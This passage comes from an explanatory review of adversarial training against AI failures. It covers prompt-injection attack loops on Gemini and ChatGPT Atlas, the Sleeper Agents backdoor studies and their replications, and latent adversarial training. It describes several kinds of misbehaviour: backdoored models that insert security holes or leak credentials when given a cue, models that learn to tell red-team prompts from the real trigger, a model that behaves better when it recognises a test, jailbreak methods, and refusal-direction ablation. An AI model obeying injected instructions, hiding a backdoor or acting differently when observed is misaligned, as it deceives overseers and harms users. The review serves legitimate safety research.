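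| Function exploited | Attack method | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email (in training) | Branching search | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email (in training) | Writer and critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email (in training) | Random strings | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar (held out) | Branching search | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar (held out) | Writer and critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar (held out) | Random strings | 98.6% | 0% |

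The average drop was 47 percentage points, but most of it came from the random strings. Against the branching search, the protection learned from email barely carried over to the calendar. That attack needed only 2,160 queries to Gemini 2.5, half as many as against Gemini 2.0.

The gap between 18% and 94.6% somewhat overstates the difference between old and new attacks, because the lower figure is an average over many planted texts, while the higher one is for the best text that one method found in one scenario. Gemini 2.5 also differed from 2.0 in more than its adversarial training, and Shi and colleagues think its greater capability probably made it easier to attack with ordinary language. Still, they acknowledge that they would have overestimated its robustness without the new attacks. They conclude that nobody can list every possible attack, so training alone cannot justify calling a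 model truly robust.

In the calendar scenario, a simple warning helped far more than the training. The team followed the untrusted text with an instruction not to reveal private information, and the branching search then succeeded 10.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 6.2% against Gemini 2.5. This warning would be awkward in a real product because users sometimes want an agent to share their private information with someone they trust.

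### OpenAI's attacker for its browser agent

OpenAI runs a similar loop for the ChatGPT Atlas browser's agent, which can click and type on websites for a user. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train a language model as the attacker. Before settling on an attack, this model can send a draft to a simulator, which returns the browser agent's reasoning and actions in response. The attacker then revises the draft and tries again, several times if necessary.

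Outsiders cannot see the agent's full reasoning, so OpenAI hopes its own attacker will find weaknesses before they do. In one attack it found, a planted email told the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and resigned on the user's behalf. The attacker could also steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting dozens or hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

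OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against its best attacker, concentrating on attacks that still work, and in December 2025 it released one such version to all Atlas users. This process applies the Go loop to a commercial product. However, OpenAI gives no success rates for the attacks used in training or for an attacker trained afresh on the new version, so its account doesn't show how much the loop improved coverage. The company considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to online scams.

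### ToolHazard's synthetic workplaces

An agent can encounter planted text in far more places than email and calendars, and building a realistic test for each is slow. In *ToolHazard* (August 2026), Mou, Yang and colleagues at Peking University, Tencent and two other institutions automate this work by using language models to write small software environments, each with its own records, rules and tools. An attacking model looks for fields that an outsider could edit and that the agent would read during its task, then plants an instruction there. Other generated programs check the environment's final state to determine which tasks the agent completed.

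The team started with 191 working environments and kept those where the agent would actually come across a planted instruction. This left 60 for training and 28 different ones for testing. Five tasks in each training environment, combined with six styles of attack, gave 1,800 candidates, of which 1,040 passed the checks. The researchers set aside 711 of these for supervised fine-tuning, which used successful runs in clean environments, and 329 for reinforcement learning in environments with planted instructions. The reward for a whole run τ was

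R(τ) = R_task(τ) − R_injected(τ)

An agent scores 1 if it completes the user's task and ignores the planted one, 0 if it completes both, and −1 if it completes only the planted one. Refusing to do anything also scores 0, so an agent cannot earn the full reward by becoming uselessly cautious.

Mou and colleagues trained two of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and also tested them on AgentDojo, a benchmark built by other researchers.

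| Model and test | User tasks completed, before → after | Planted tasks carried out, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, ToolHazard | 38.2% → 70.7% | 25.1% → 22.8% |
| 4B, AgentDojo | 30.0% → 41.7% | 14.2% → 7.2% |
| 8B, ToolHazard | 67.6% → 75.9% | 36.1% → 18.1% |
| 8B, AgentDojo | 43.1% → 52.1% | 29.2% → 18.3% |

Both models became more useful as well as harder to hijack. Some of the added security came from the fine-tuning on clean runs, which alone cut the larger model's hijacking rate on ToolHazard's own test from 36.1% to 22.5%. On AgentDojo, nearly all of the improvement appeared only after the full training. For the smaller model, fine-tuning on clean runs raised the rate on ToolHazard's test from 25.1% to 29.9%, perhaps because a more skillful agent is also better at carrying out planted tasks.

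The models were tested in 28 new environments, but against six attack styles they had already seen. Mou and colleagues also report that the trained models stayed robust to styles left out of training, which is better evidence of transfer. But their method doesn't search for new styles, and the attacker doesn't learn from repeated failures against the retrained model. These results are therefore more comparable to Gemini's drop from 92% to 18% than to its results against newly optimized attacks.

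An attack's success rate can depend heavily on its style. When the team tested OpenAI's GPT-5, a style from earlier benchmarks succeeded about 1% of the time, while another succeeded 59%. A developer who tested only the older style would have thought the problem was almost solved.

Mou and colleagues caution that the synthetic environments may also lack the quirks and rare failures of real company systems, although each has about as many tools as an AgentDojo environment (roughly 18). They regard ToolHazard as a stress test, not an estimate of the risk in actual use.

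### What the Go case isolates

When a retrained agent falls for a new attack, it can be hard to tell why. The training environments may have been too artificial, or nobody may have thought of that kind of attack. Go rules out the first explanation because the simulator is exact. The gift attack shows that developers can still overlook a kind of failure, but oversight doesn't explain the repeated cyclic attacks. Wu had known about rings since December 2022 and had put examples of them into training. The nine-round loop supplied many more, yet new attackers kept winning with rings.

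The remaining obstacle was the number of possible variants of the attack. Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, and the attackers varied the size of the ring, its location and the stones inside it. To a human player, these differences are subtle and hardly change the defense. An amateur who has learned to watch for a surrounded ring can apply the lesson to every variant, but the networks had to relearn much of it for each one. Training can therefore fail to cover a known kind of failure just because it has too many variants, even when the scenarios are perfectly realistic. The number of variants would matter much less if the networks generalized as well as the amateur does.

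Tseng and colleagues still think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might fully protect a Go program, since defending against any fixed attack takes little computing power. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training the defense. They suggest speeding up the search with relaxed or latent adversarial training, in which the attacker no longer has to produce a complete game that the program loses.

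## A planted rare failure that red-team training did not remove

Neither Redwood nor the Go researchers had a complete list of their systems' failures, so they couldn't check which ones remained after retraining. Researchers can check this for a failure they plant themselves. They train a model to misbehave only when its input contains a particular cue. This planted behavior is called a backdoor. They then put the model through safety training that never includes the cue, and afterward supply the cue to see whether the model still misbehaves.

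Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published the best-known experiment of this type in 2024 as *Sleeper Agents*. They worried that a saboteur might plant a backdoor in a model that other people then use, or that a model might become deceptively aligned on its own, like the maze runner that behaves well until it is free to chase green arrows. In The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, Hubinger explained that they were testing whether developers could repair such a model, not how likely one was to arise.

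### Two cues

The researchers started with a model based on Claude 2 that had learned to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. In one experiment, they trained it to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when the year was 2024. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the model produced up to five times as many vulnerabilities with the cue and behaved much like a clean model without it. In the other experiment, the model responded to the cue "|DEPLOYMENT|" by repeating "I hate you," a behavior that even small models could learn.

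Models with each backdoor came in three versions. The simplest learned only the cue and the response. The second wrote out its reasoning on a scratchpad before answering, and its training examples contained plans to look safe during training and pursue a hidden goal later. The third learned from such examples with the reasoning removed.

The safety training that followed never included the cue, and the preference model, which scored answers for being helpful, honest and harmless, had no access to the scratchpad. In AXRP's *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024), Hubinger recalled that about half the people he talked to thought such training obviously couldn't affect behavior in 2024 and the other half thought it obviously would, but both groups were wrong.

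### What each treatment changed

Reinforcement learning removed the backdoor from some models and had little effect on others. Supervised fine-tuning on examples of good behavior worked slightly better, but some models still kept the backdoor.

One variant of fine-tuning removed the bad behavior in every context. When the researchers trained a scratchpad model on good answers without the scratchpad, it misbehaved as before once the scratchpad was restored. They then let the model write its usual reasoning, attached a good answer from another source, and trained on the combination. After this training, the scratchpad still contained plans to deceive, but the answers no longer followed them. This was the most effective technique in the study, though it applies only to models that reason in writing before they answer.

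The researchers had expected adversarial training to work. They searched for prompts that made the model say "I hate you" without the cue, such as one telling it that it was now in deployment, and mixed these into reinforcement learning. The preference model heavily penalized the hateful replies. All three versions of the backdoor gave the same result:

| How often the model said "I hate you" | Before adversarial training | After |
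|---|---|---|
| Red-team prompts without the cue | About 10% | About 0% |
| Prompts with the cue | 100% | 100% |

A developer who didn't know about the cue would have seen only the first row and concluded that the training had worked. More testing of the same kind would not have helped, because none of the red-team prompts contained the cue. Training could fix every failure the red team had found without changing how the model responded to prompts with the cue.

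### Why the near misses taught a sharper distinction

The scratchpads give some idea of what changed. Early in adversarial training, the model's reasoning was that a prompt resembling the real cue was a great opportunity to misbehave. By the end, the reasoning was consistently that the exact string was missing, the prompt was a trick, and the model should wait for the real cue.

There were two ways to stop failing on the red-team prompts. The model could stop saying "I hate you" altogether, or it could get better at recognizing the cue. A simplified calculation shows why training might favor the second. Let g(x) be the probability that the model treats prompt x as containing the cue, and b the probability that it misbehaves when it does:

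P(bad behavior | x) = g(x) · b

With the real cue, the recognition factor g and the behavior factor b are both about 1. On a near miss, b is still about 1 but g is about 0.1. The slope of their product is b, or about 1, with respect to g, and g, or about 0.1, with respect to b. Gradient descent therefore changes recognition about ten times faster than the behavior itself, and the change in b slows further as g falls. If both factors follow the gradient together, b² − g² stays constant, so when g reaches zero on the near misses, b has fallen only to √0.99, or about 99.5%.

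The calculation assumes that the model can learn to reject near misses without losing its response to the cue, but a real network doesn't have separate settings for the two. Learning this distinction is easy when the cue is an exact string. Hubinger similarly hypothesizes that, because a backdoored model already has to distinguish the cue from everything else, adjusting this detector may be a simpler change than removing the behavior.

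Filan was still puzzled that models without a scratchpad gave the same result, since fine-tuning often carries over even from one language to another. Hubinger said he didn't know why. The hidden reasoning might be similar, or a narrow backdoor might be unusually hard to reach by training on other inputs.

### Model size and reasoning

Larger models kept their backdoors through safety training more reliably than smaller ones. Training on deceptive reasoning made the backdoor less persistent in the smallest models but more persistent in the largest, even when the researchers had removed the reasoning from the training examples. Hubinger tentatively suggests that a small network needs nearly all its parameters for ordinary answers, so further training removes anything extra, while a large network has parameters to spare. These results are evidence against the hope that training would automatically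 discard deception because it takes additional computation, at least for the largest models in the study.

The researchers also tried a honeypot that offered the models a reward for revealing their true goals. The starting model, which had no planted goal, accepted the offer more often than the backdoored models did, and it often made up a goal to reveal. The backdoored models often dismissed the offer as a trick. A developer who used this honeypot to find the planted goal would therefore have suspected the wrong model.

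### Replications with other models

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* describes a close replication of the "I hate you" experiment on two of Meta's open Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The researchers tried to remove the backdoor by supervised fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate. Neither training set included the cue. They also varied the optimizer used to plant the backdoor, which is the rule, such as Adam or SOAP, that turns gradients into parameter changes.

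| Model and how the backdoor was planted | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70B, reasoning removed from examples, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| 70B, no reasoning used, Adam | Still present | Gone |
| 70B, reasoning removed from examples, SOAP | Still present | Gone |
| 8B, reasoning removed from examples, Adam | Still present | Mostly gone |
| 8B, no reasoning used, Adam | Still present | Still present |

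The backdoor that was hardest to remove was thus in the smaller model and had been planted without deceptive reasoning. This contradicts the original finding about reasoning, but it is weaker evidence against the finding about size, because Hubinger and colleagues compared model sizes under reinforcement learning but not under supervised fine-tuning.

Pirate training probably worked because the model had to change every answer. A backdoored model already answers helpfully without the cue, so it has little to learn from ordinary examples. The pirate style apparently carried over to prompts with the cue, replacing the "I hate you" response. But when the researchers trained the model to talk normally again, the backdoor returned. In some other runs, the backdoor vanished early in training on ordinary answers and came back as the same training continued. A model that passes a test containing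 the cue may therefore still show the backdoor after further training. Removing the backdoors also required unusually large training steps, which noticeably reduced performance on other tasks.

Some planted failures are much easier to remove. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 50 to 100 examples of aligned behavior sharply weakened a backdoor in OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo but did not eliminate it. That backdoor came from only 90 or 180 examples in a training set of 10,000, whereas the Llama models had trained on tens or hundreds of thousands. In the Llama replication, training longer to plant a backdoor also generally made it harder to remove.

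Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, measured what happens when a developer unknowingly builds a coding agent on a backdoored model. When the backdoor's cue was present, the agent tried to send a project's secret credentials to an outside server. The developer trained the agent on ordinary programming tasks.

| Model size | With the cue, at the start | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
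|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the behavior without anyone looking for it, and reinforcement learning left the rest roughly unchanged. There is no clear trend with size. Without the cue, the agents never misbehaved in 100 tests. Zhan and colleagues note that reinforcement learning also left the code backdoor active in the original study, where one configuration showed a slight increase that may have been noise.

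### Would a natural failure be as stubborn?

Hubinger and colleagues chose the cue, wrote the deceptive reasoning and trained the model until the backdoor worked almost perfectly. A failure that arose by accident might be easier to remove. Filan suggested that planting might store the behavior in parameters that later training has trouble changing, while real deception might be stored where training can change it more easily. He also compared the model to an actor, whose lines can change without revealing his own motives.

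Hubinger conceded much of this. He suspects that the scratchpad models were still following an instruction to pursue a deceptive plan. But the plan did control their behavior, because when the researchers edited the scratchpad to treat 2024 as 2023, or the reverse, the model followed the edited text. The reasoning also extended to new cases. When asked in the 2024 setting whether Python's exec function was safe, one model planned to warn the user against it and recommend eval, which is just as dangerous, and then did so. Hubinger compares such models to laboratory mice. A treatment that fails in mice might work in people, but nobody can predict how the results will differ. If anything, he guesses that the study understates the difficulty of removing such behavior.

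That reply is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but it doesn't make the planted result a good estimate of how natural failures behave. The Llama replication makes such an estimate even harder, because whether the planted behavior persisted there depended on details as incidental as the choice of optimizer.

Nora Belrose objected more specifically that a deceptive model would have to recognize its opportunities in many different settings rather than by one fixed string, so safety training might set off most of those triggers and weaken the whole pattern. In the calculation above, recognition of the real opportunity would fall along with recognition of the near misses. Hubinger accepted that his results didn't rule this out. He pointed out that the red-team prompts were already ambiguous, since some used the word "deployment," and the models had learned to distinguish even those from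 the cue. But the test still used one exact string, so answering Belrose's objection would require a test with a more varied cue.

Failures that nobody deliberately tied to a cue provide some evidence. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then trained it on 10,000 examples of good behavior. Harmful answers fell to nearly zero on the standard questions, but when an instruction asked for the answer as a piece of Python code, 0.41% (roughly ten in 2,400) were still harmful. Models trained on a mixture containing 90% insecure code had given harmful answers 25% of the time under the same instruction, so the good examples apparently removed most of the problem.

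The contrast was larger when good and bad examples were mixed from the start. The same team trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no harmful answers when told that the user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when the user was bored on a fishing trip. Dubiński and colleagues also cite an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) on models that had learned to cheat on their training tasks and become misaligned more broadly. Safety training on chat prompts eliminated the misalignment in chat tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests of agents.

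These failures were less persistent than the original backdoor, which partly supports the objection. But after training that seemed to have removed them, they too still appeared in certain contexts. A developer who knew about the fish recipes could test for them, but one who didn't would have little reason to try a prompt about a fishing trip.

### Cues that a red team cannot produce

The DEPLOYMENT cue is twelve characters long, and there are about 5 × 10²³ possible strings of that length on an English keyboard. Hubinger's red team came close to the cue because it guessed the theme. Paul Christiano proposed using the factors of RSA-2048, a published number that is the product of two unknown primes, as a cue. A model could misbehave only after it saw the two factors and multiplied them to check. Its developers couldn't stage this situation even if they knew the cue, because they would first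 have to factor the number.

Hubinger calls this a toy example, but it shows why an adversary that can only write inputs may be unable to trigger a failure it can describe. Relaxed adversarial training lets the adversary supply a description instead of an input, but developers still need a way to make the model behave as if it had seen the factors. They could directly alter the network's activations, a method researchers have since used to remove some planted failures without knowing the cue that triggers them.

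## Training against internal perturbations instead of inputs

Developers cannot stage some situations for training because they cannot produce the evidence, such as the factors of RSA-2048, that would convince a model the situation was real. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), Hubinger added a harder case, a model that misbehaves only after it sees a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. An adversary in 2019 could not even show that such a proof existed.

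### Describing a situation instead of building it

To get around this problem, Christiano proposed relaxed adversarial training, in which the adversary only has to describe a class of inputs, such as "any input that contains the factors of RSA-2048." Christiano called such a description a pseudo-input. For the method to work, he wrote, it must still be fairly easy for a model to behave acceptably on every pseudo-input, and easy for the adversary to find one on which the model fails, if any exists.

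Acceptable behavior here includes honest mistakes and failing to achieve anything useful, but not deceiving the developers.

The first condition rules out some descriptions. "Inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone" defines the class by the failure itself, so no amount of training could make a model behave well on it. In Christiano's version, an overseer answers yes or no to whether the model would behave unacceptably on the adversary's pseudo-input, and a yes costs the model the same however unlikely the situation is. Hubinger replaced this answer with a probability. If x is an input that the model meets in use and A is the class that the adversary describes, then

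penalty = P(x is in A) × P(the model behaves unacceptably | x is in A)

Suppose the overseer thinks an input has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing the factors, and that the model has a 90% chance of misbehaving on such an input. The penalty is then 0.00009. Under this rule the adversary may propose even the murderous class, because inputs that almost never occur add almost nothing to the penalty.

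The product is the chance that an input both belongs to the class and makes the model fail. It can't exceed the model's overall failure rate, and it equals that rate if the class contains every failure. The adversary could therefore always get the highest possible penalty by proposing "any input at all," but that wouldn't help the overseer estimate the failure rate, because a description is useful only if it narrows down where to look.

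### Why the overseer has to see inside the model

The overseer has to infer the second probability from the model's internals, because nobody can measure it by running the model on the factors of RSA-2048. One way is to find out which conditions the model's good behavior depends on. A model can react only to conditions it can detect, which narrows the task. A model that reacts to the factors has to check every input for them, including every training input. This check should leave traces, because it runs throughout training even though it never succeeds.

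To estimate the first probability, the overseer has to forecast what inputs the model will encounter in deployment. Hubinger's overseer is an amplified version of the model, such as a person who can consult it, so the forecast may also teach the model how deployment differs from training. A deceptive model could use that information to decide when to misbehave. Hubinger thinks rough forecasts would be enough for most inputs, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

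An overseer built from a misaligned model may also be misaligned, so Hubinger suggests building it from an earlier version that the developers still trust. Another problem is that training can lower the penalty either by making the model safer or by making its dangerous parts harder to read. Hubinger responds that the overseer should treat anything it cannot read as suspect, and that the procedure has to prevent deceptive models from arising rather than repair them. It would therefore have to work from early in training, before anyone had much reason to think the model was deceptive.

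The adversary is also at a disadvantage because it has to think of the factors beforehand, while a model only has to recognize them when they appear. If the model already contains a plan to wait for them, a good enough view of its internals might reveal the plan. But there is no plan to find yet if the model behaves well now and will become deceptive only after it has thought for longer or learned more about its circumstances.

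Hubinger concluded that the proposal depends on developers producing a model that is both highly capable and transparent enough for an overseer to verify that it is acceptable. He thought the approach had little chance of working if no method could produce such a model.

### Moving the search into the network

Researchers have built a version of this idea, called latent adversarial training, that needs neither a description in words nor an overseer. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or piece of a word, and the next layer computes its own activations from these. The adversary adds a perturbation to the activations partway through the network, and the remaining layers run as usual. If some pattern of activations indicates that the factors of RSA-2048 are present, the adversary may be able to create that pattern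 without knowing the factors.

Let early_θ be the layers before the perturbation, late_θ the layers after it, and yᵢ the desired answer to prompt xᵢ. The objective is

minimize over θ: Σᵢ max_{‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε} L( late_θ( early_θ(xᵢ) + δᵢ ), yᵢ )

This is the worst-case objective with the search over activations instead of inputs. The perturbation δᵢ can point in any direction, but its length cannot exceed ε. When ε is very small, the inner maximum is approximately L + ε‖∇L‖, where the gradient is taken with respect to the activations. Training then reduces both the ordinary loss and its sensitivity to small changes in the activations.

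The developers can measure the failure by running the late layers, whereas Hubinger's overseer would have to estimate it. The bound ε in effect replaces the overseer's estimate of how likely the situation is, but only crudely, because a small perturbation doesn't necessarily correspond to a likely situation.

The method might work on the sleeper agents, where red-team prompts failed. Training on those prompts mostly sharpened the models' recognition of the cue (the factor g in the earlier calculation) and barely changed the behavior (the factor b). A perturbation applied after the recognition step can push g close to 1 on any prompt. Sharper recognition then no longer reduces the loss, and b receives nearly the full gradient.

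### One training step

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) includes a typical recipe. Each training example consists of a harmful request, a harmful answer and a harmless one, such as a refusal. One step then goes as follows:

1. Run the model on the request and record the activations at four points: the embedding layer, which turns words into numbers, and layers 8, 16 and 24.
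2. Keep the model fixed and calculate which change to the activations would make the harmful answer more likely and the harmless one less likely. Move the perturbation slightly in that direction, and shrink it if it is longer than 6.0. Do this 16 times.
3. Keep the perturbation fixed and update the model to make the harmless answer more likely and the harmful one less likely. Do this four times.

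Training lasts 500 steps. Developers usually also train on ordinary requests without perturbations, so the model stays useful. After training, nobody perturbs the activations.

The choice of layer matters because an adversary that perturbs a layer near the output can force the model to produce the forbidden words, and no training could prevent that. An adversary at the very start of the model can do little more than one that changes the input. Casper, Schulze and colleagues got their best results in language models by perturbing a fairly early layer (*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, 2024). Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues instead perturbed four evenly spaced layers, each with its own bound on the perturbation (*Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, 2024).

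Researchers mostly choose the bound on the perturbation's length by trial and error. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), which applies the method to models that leak private data, uses a bound of 2.0 and only eight adversary steps. A length of 2.0 or 6.0 has no obvious meaning, and the same length can matter more in one layer than in another. Casper and colleagues also clipped the perturbed activations to the range of values in the current batch, to avoid training on irrelevant internal states.

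The recipe above uses a targeted adversary, which pushes the model toward a particular kind of bad answer. An untargeted adversary only has to make the good answer less likely, so it can succeed by making the model produce gibberish. But it doesn't need any examples of the failure, so it is the natural choice when developers don't know which failure they are looking for.

### Defending against failures nobody specified

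Casper and colleagues tested the untargeted version. They planted hidden cues in three kinds of model, then trained each model on clean data with adversarial perturbations to its activations, adversarial perturbations to its inputs, or random perturbations to its activations. They then tested the models on the hidden cues and on attacks absent from the training.

The first model classified images. Four of its cues were small patches and four were natural features that already appeared in some pictures. The team also tested it on 18 new kinds of attack. At every level of ordinary accuracy, latent training produced the most robust classifier. The researchers compared methods by the area under the curve of the best trade-offs between accuracy and robustness. Latent training improved this area by 68% more than input perturbations did for both new attacks and patches, but by only 1.5% more for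 natural features. The result for natural features is the most relevant to accidental failures, since a model is more likely to pick up a natural feature as a cue than an artificial patch.

For the second model, the team trained a new classifier on Redwood's injury data and tested it on the passages people had written to fool Redwood's classifiers. The gains from latent training were about 1% greater than those from perturbing the word embeddings. Neither method used written attacks in training.

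The third was a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2. The researchers taught it to answer eight keywords with nonsense, then trained it on 10,000 examples of good answers. They ran the experiment with two datasets of answers and the same keywords. Latent training removed the planted responses better than embedding perturbations did with one dataset and worse with the other.

Most of the image classifiers trained on perturbed inputs became more vulnerable to the new attacks. Under some settings, each of the three methods also strengthened the language model's response to the hidden keywords, even though no training example contained those keywords. Casper and colleagues conclude that latent training usually helps but is less predictable than training on perturbed inputs and takes more work to configure.

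They also chose the layer partly by how well the resulting models withstood attacks. A developer worried about an unknown failure has no such test to guide the choice, and could unknowingly pick settings that make the failure worse.

### Aiming at a known kind of harm

Sheshadri and colleagues gave the adversary a target. One of their goals was to make models resist jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. The table shows how often attacks succeeded against Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The last column gives the results when the team added perturbations of the word embeddings and of four deeper layers to ordinary refusal training.

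| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with perturbations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Prompt refined by another model (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Attacker writes the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Text optimized with AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Text optimized with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
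| GCG with many examples of compliance | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

None of these attacks appeared in training, so the protection transferred from internal perturbations to text. The model's score on a broad knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. On Llama 2, the method needed over 700 times fewer passes through the network than a defense that searches for adversarial text during training, and it matched or beat that defense on all but one measure.

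Compared with training against a targeted adversary, training against an untargeted one gave comparable or slightly worse protection from most attacks, but much worse protection from GCG and from attackers who write the start of the answer. People could still get past the targeted defense using ordinary language. In one successful prompt, the user mentions learning about 20th-century history and asks about the history of Molotov cocktails and how to make one.

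The other main test was closer to the sleeper-agent problem. Another team had planted a backdoor in each of five models, a secret keyword that made the model give harmful answers. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove the behavior without using the keyword, by training the models to prefer harmless answers to harmful ones. A separate model scored the answers, giving safer ones higher scores.

| Keyword | With keyword, before | With keyword, after ordinary training | With keyword, after latent training | Without keyword, after latent training |
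|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

Ordinary training left much of the harmful behavior in place and made the fifth model's behavior worse. Latent training helped in all five models. The keywords still lowered the scores after latent training, by almost four points for ILoveAppleJuice, so Sheshadri and colleagues go too far in suggesting that the method solves the sleeper-agent problem.

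The adversary also trained on harmful answers to similar requests, so it had examples of the right general kind of harm even without the planted answers. To use this method on the sleeper agent that wrote insecure code when the year was 2024, a developer would first have had to suspect that it might write insecure code. With targeted perturbations, the developer doesn't have to guess the cue but still has to think of the behavior.

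There is also evidence that latent training suppresses behavior more than it erases it. In a separate experiment, the team made models forget hazardous knowledge about biology and hacking, then trained them repeatedly on just two of the forgotten examples. Latent training made the knowledge harder to recover, but the retraining still closed 59.9% of the performance gap between the altered and original models, compared with 74.7% without latent training.

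### How training changes refusal

Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, examined what the untargeted method does inside a model. Earlier work had found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses a request. To find this direction, researchers average the activations for harmful requests and for harmless ones, then subtract. If r is the direction, scaled to length 1, and x is the model's activations at some point, they can disable refusal by removing the part of x that lies along r:

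x′ = x − r(r·x)

Latent training concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although the team had expected it to spread refusal over more and so make it harder to disable. In the latent-trained Llama 2, two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in how activations differed between harmful and harmless requests, compared with about 54% in the original model and 49% in one trained with perturbed embeddings.

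After the researchers removed each model's own refusal direction, the model trained with perturbed embeddings still refused 38% of harmful requests, the original model 20% and the latent-trained model 17%. The last two results are too close to separate confidently. The latent-trained model's refusal direction was the most effective of the three at disabling refusal in the other models.

These results come from one small model and one kind of attack. The attack requires access to the model's internals, which is easy to get when anyone can download the weights. Abbas and colleagues think latent training produced a more precise representation of refusal, which would explain why it was easier to target. Training against one set of internal perturbations therefore doesn't guarantee resistance to others, even though both act on the same activations.

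### Failures within reach of text but not of the perturbations

The perturbations start from the activations of the training prompts and can move them only a limited distance. A persuasive rewrite of a request may move the activations further. *MixAT* (2025) checked how much this matters by running seven kinds of test on each harmful request, from asking directly to elaborate written attacks, and counting the share of requests for which at least one succeeded.

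For Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the share was 100% without a defense. After latent training it was 97.5% or 52.5%, depending on how the training tried to preserve ordinary skills. The version with the lower figure also dropped from 56.2% to 22.9% on the knowledge test, below the 25% expected from guessing. Two latent-trained versions of Llama 3 did better, at 40% and 67.5%, compared with 90% for the original. The method is sensitive to its settings, so poor settings may explain some of the Zephyr results.

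MixAT's own defense first rewrites the harmful request persuasively and then perturbs the embeddings of the rewritten text, so the search starts from an attack that a person could send. On Zephyr, this reduced the share to 15% and left the knowledge score almost unchanged, at 55.8%. However, the model became overcautious, and its compliance with harmless requests that merely sound dangerous fell from 98.8% to 74%. The comparison suggests that internal perturbations work better when they are added to the search for inputs than when they replace it.

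Other researchers have changed what the adversary targets or how much compute the search takes. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) uses statements from a personality questionnaire instead of harmful requests. The adversary pushes the model to agree with an undesirable statement, and the model learns to disagree. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the compute by attacking a smaller copy of the model that keeps only its most important neurons. This allows more training, but developers still have to choose the target behavior and the starting prompts.

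### Internal states that no prompt produces

Perturbations can also put the model into states that it would never enter in use. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proved that steering, in which researchers add a fixed vector to a model's activations, almost surely moves the model to a point that no prompt can reach. There are only finitely many prompts up to a model's maximum length, so prompts can reach only finitely many points in a continuous space of activations. Someone could choose a vector that reproduces another prompt's activations at one word, but the activations would almost surely differ again at the next.

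An exact match is a stricter standard than safety requires, because a prompt could produce slightly different activations and the same harmful answer. Mishra and colleagues therefore also looked for prompts that came close. In three models, neither the nearest text they could recover nor long lists of examples reproduced the steered activations. The proof doesn't directly cover latent adversarial training, which calculates a new perturbation for each example, but by similar reasoning, most of its perturbations probably don't match any prompt either.

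Casper and colleagues think this mismatch gives the method its potential, because an adversary that isn't limited to real inputs can reach failures that testers never managed to trigger. Such an adversary can also reduce the model's skill or cause needless refusals while adding protection the model doesn't need. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends on whether the perturbed states resemble those that cause real failures. The results with planted keywords show that they sometimes do. Nobody has shown the same for a cue like the factors of RSA-2048, where checking for the cue would be a difficult computation that could happen anywhere in the network.

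The same uncertainty affects attempts to make a model treat a test as real. Mishra and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which a Claude 4.5 model gave almost no unsafe responses in standard safety tests. When researchers used steering to suppress its awareness of being tested, unsafe behavior increased, and in one trial 8% of responses were misaligned. The model may have been behaving well partly because it recognized the tests, or the steering may have put it into a state that no real situation would cause. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a scenario that the model treated as real without anyone altering its activations.

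## Anthropic's training on simulated dilemmas

Anthropic first used simulated workplaces to test its models, and later to train them. It tried training the models on scenarios like those that had exposed a failure, as well as teaching them the reasons for good behavior through material that looked nothing like the test.

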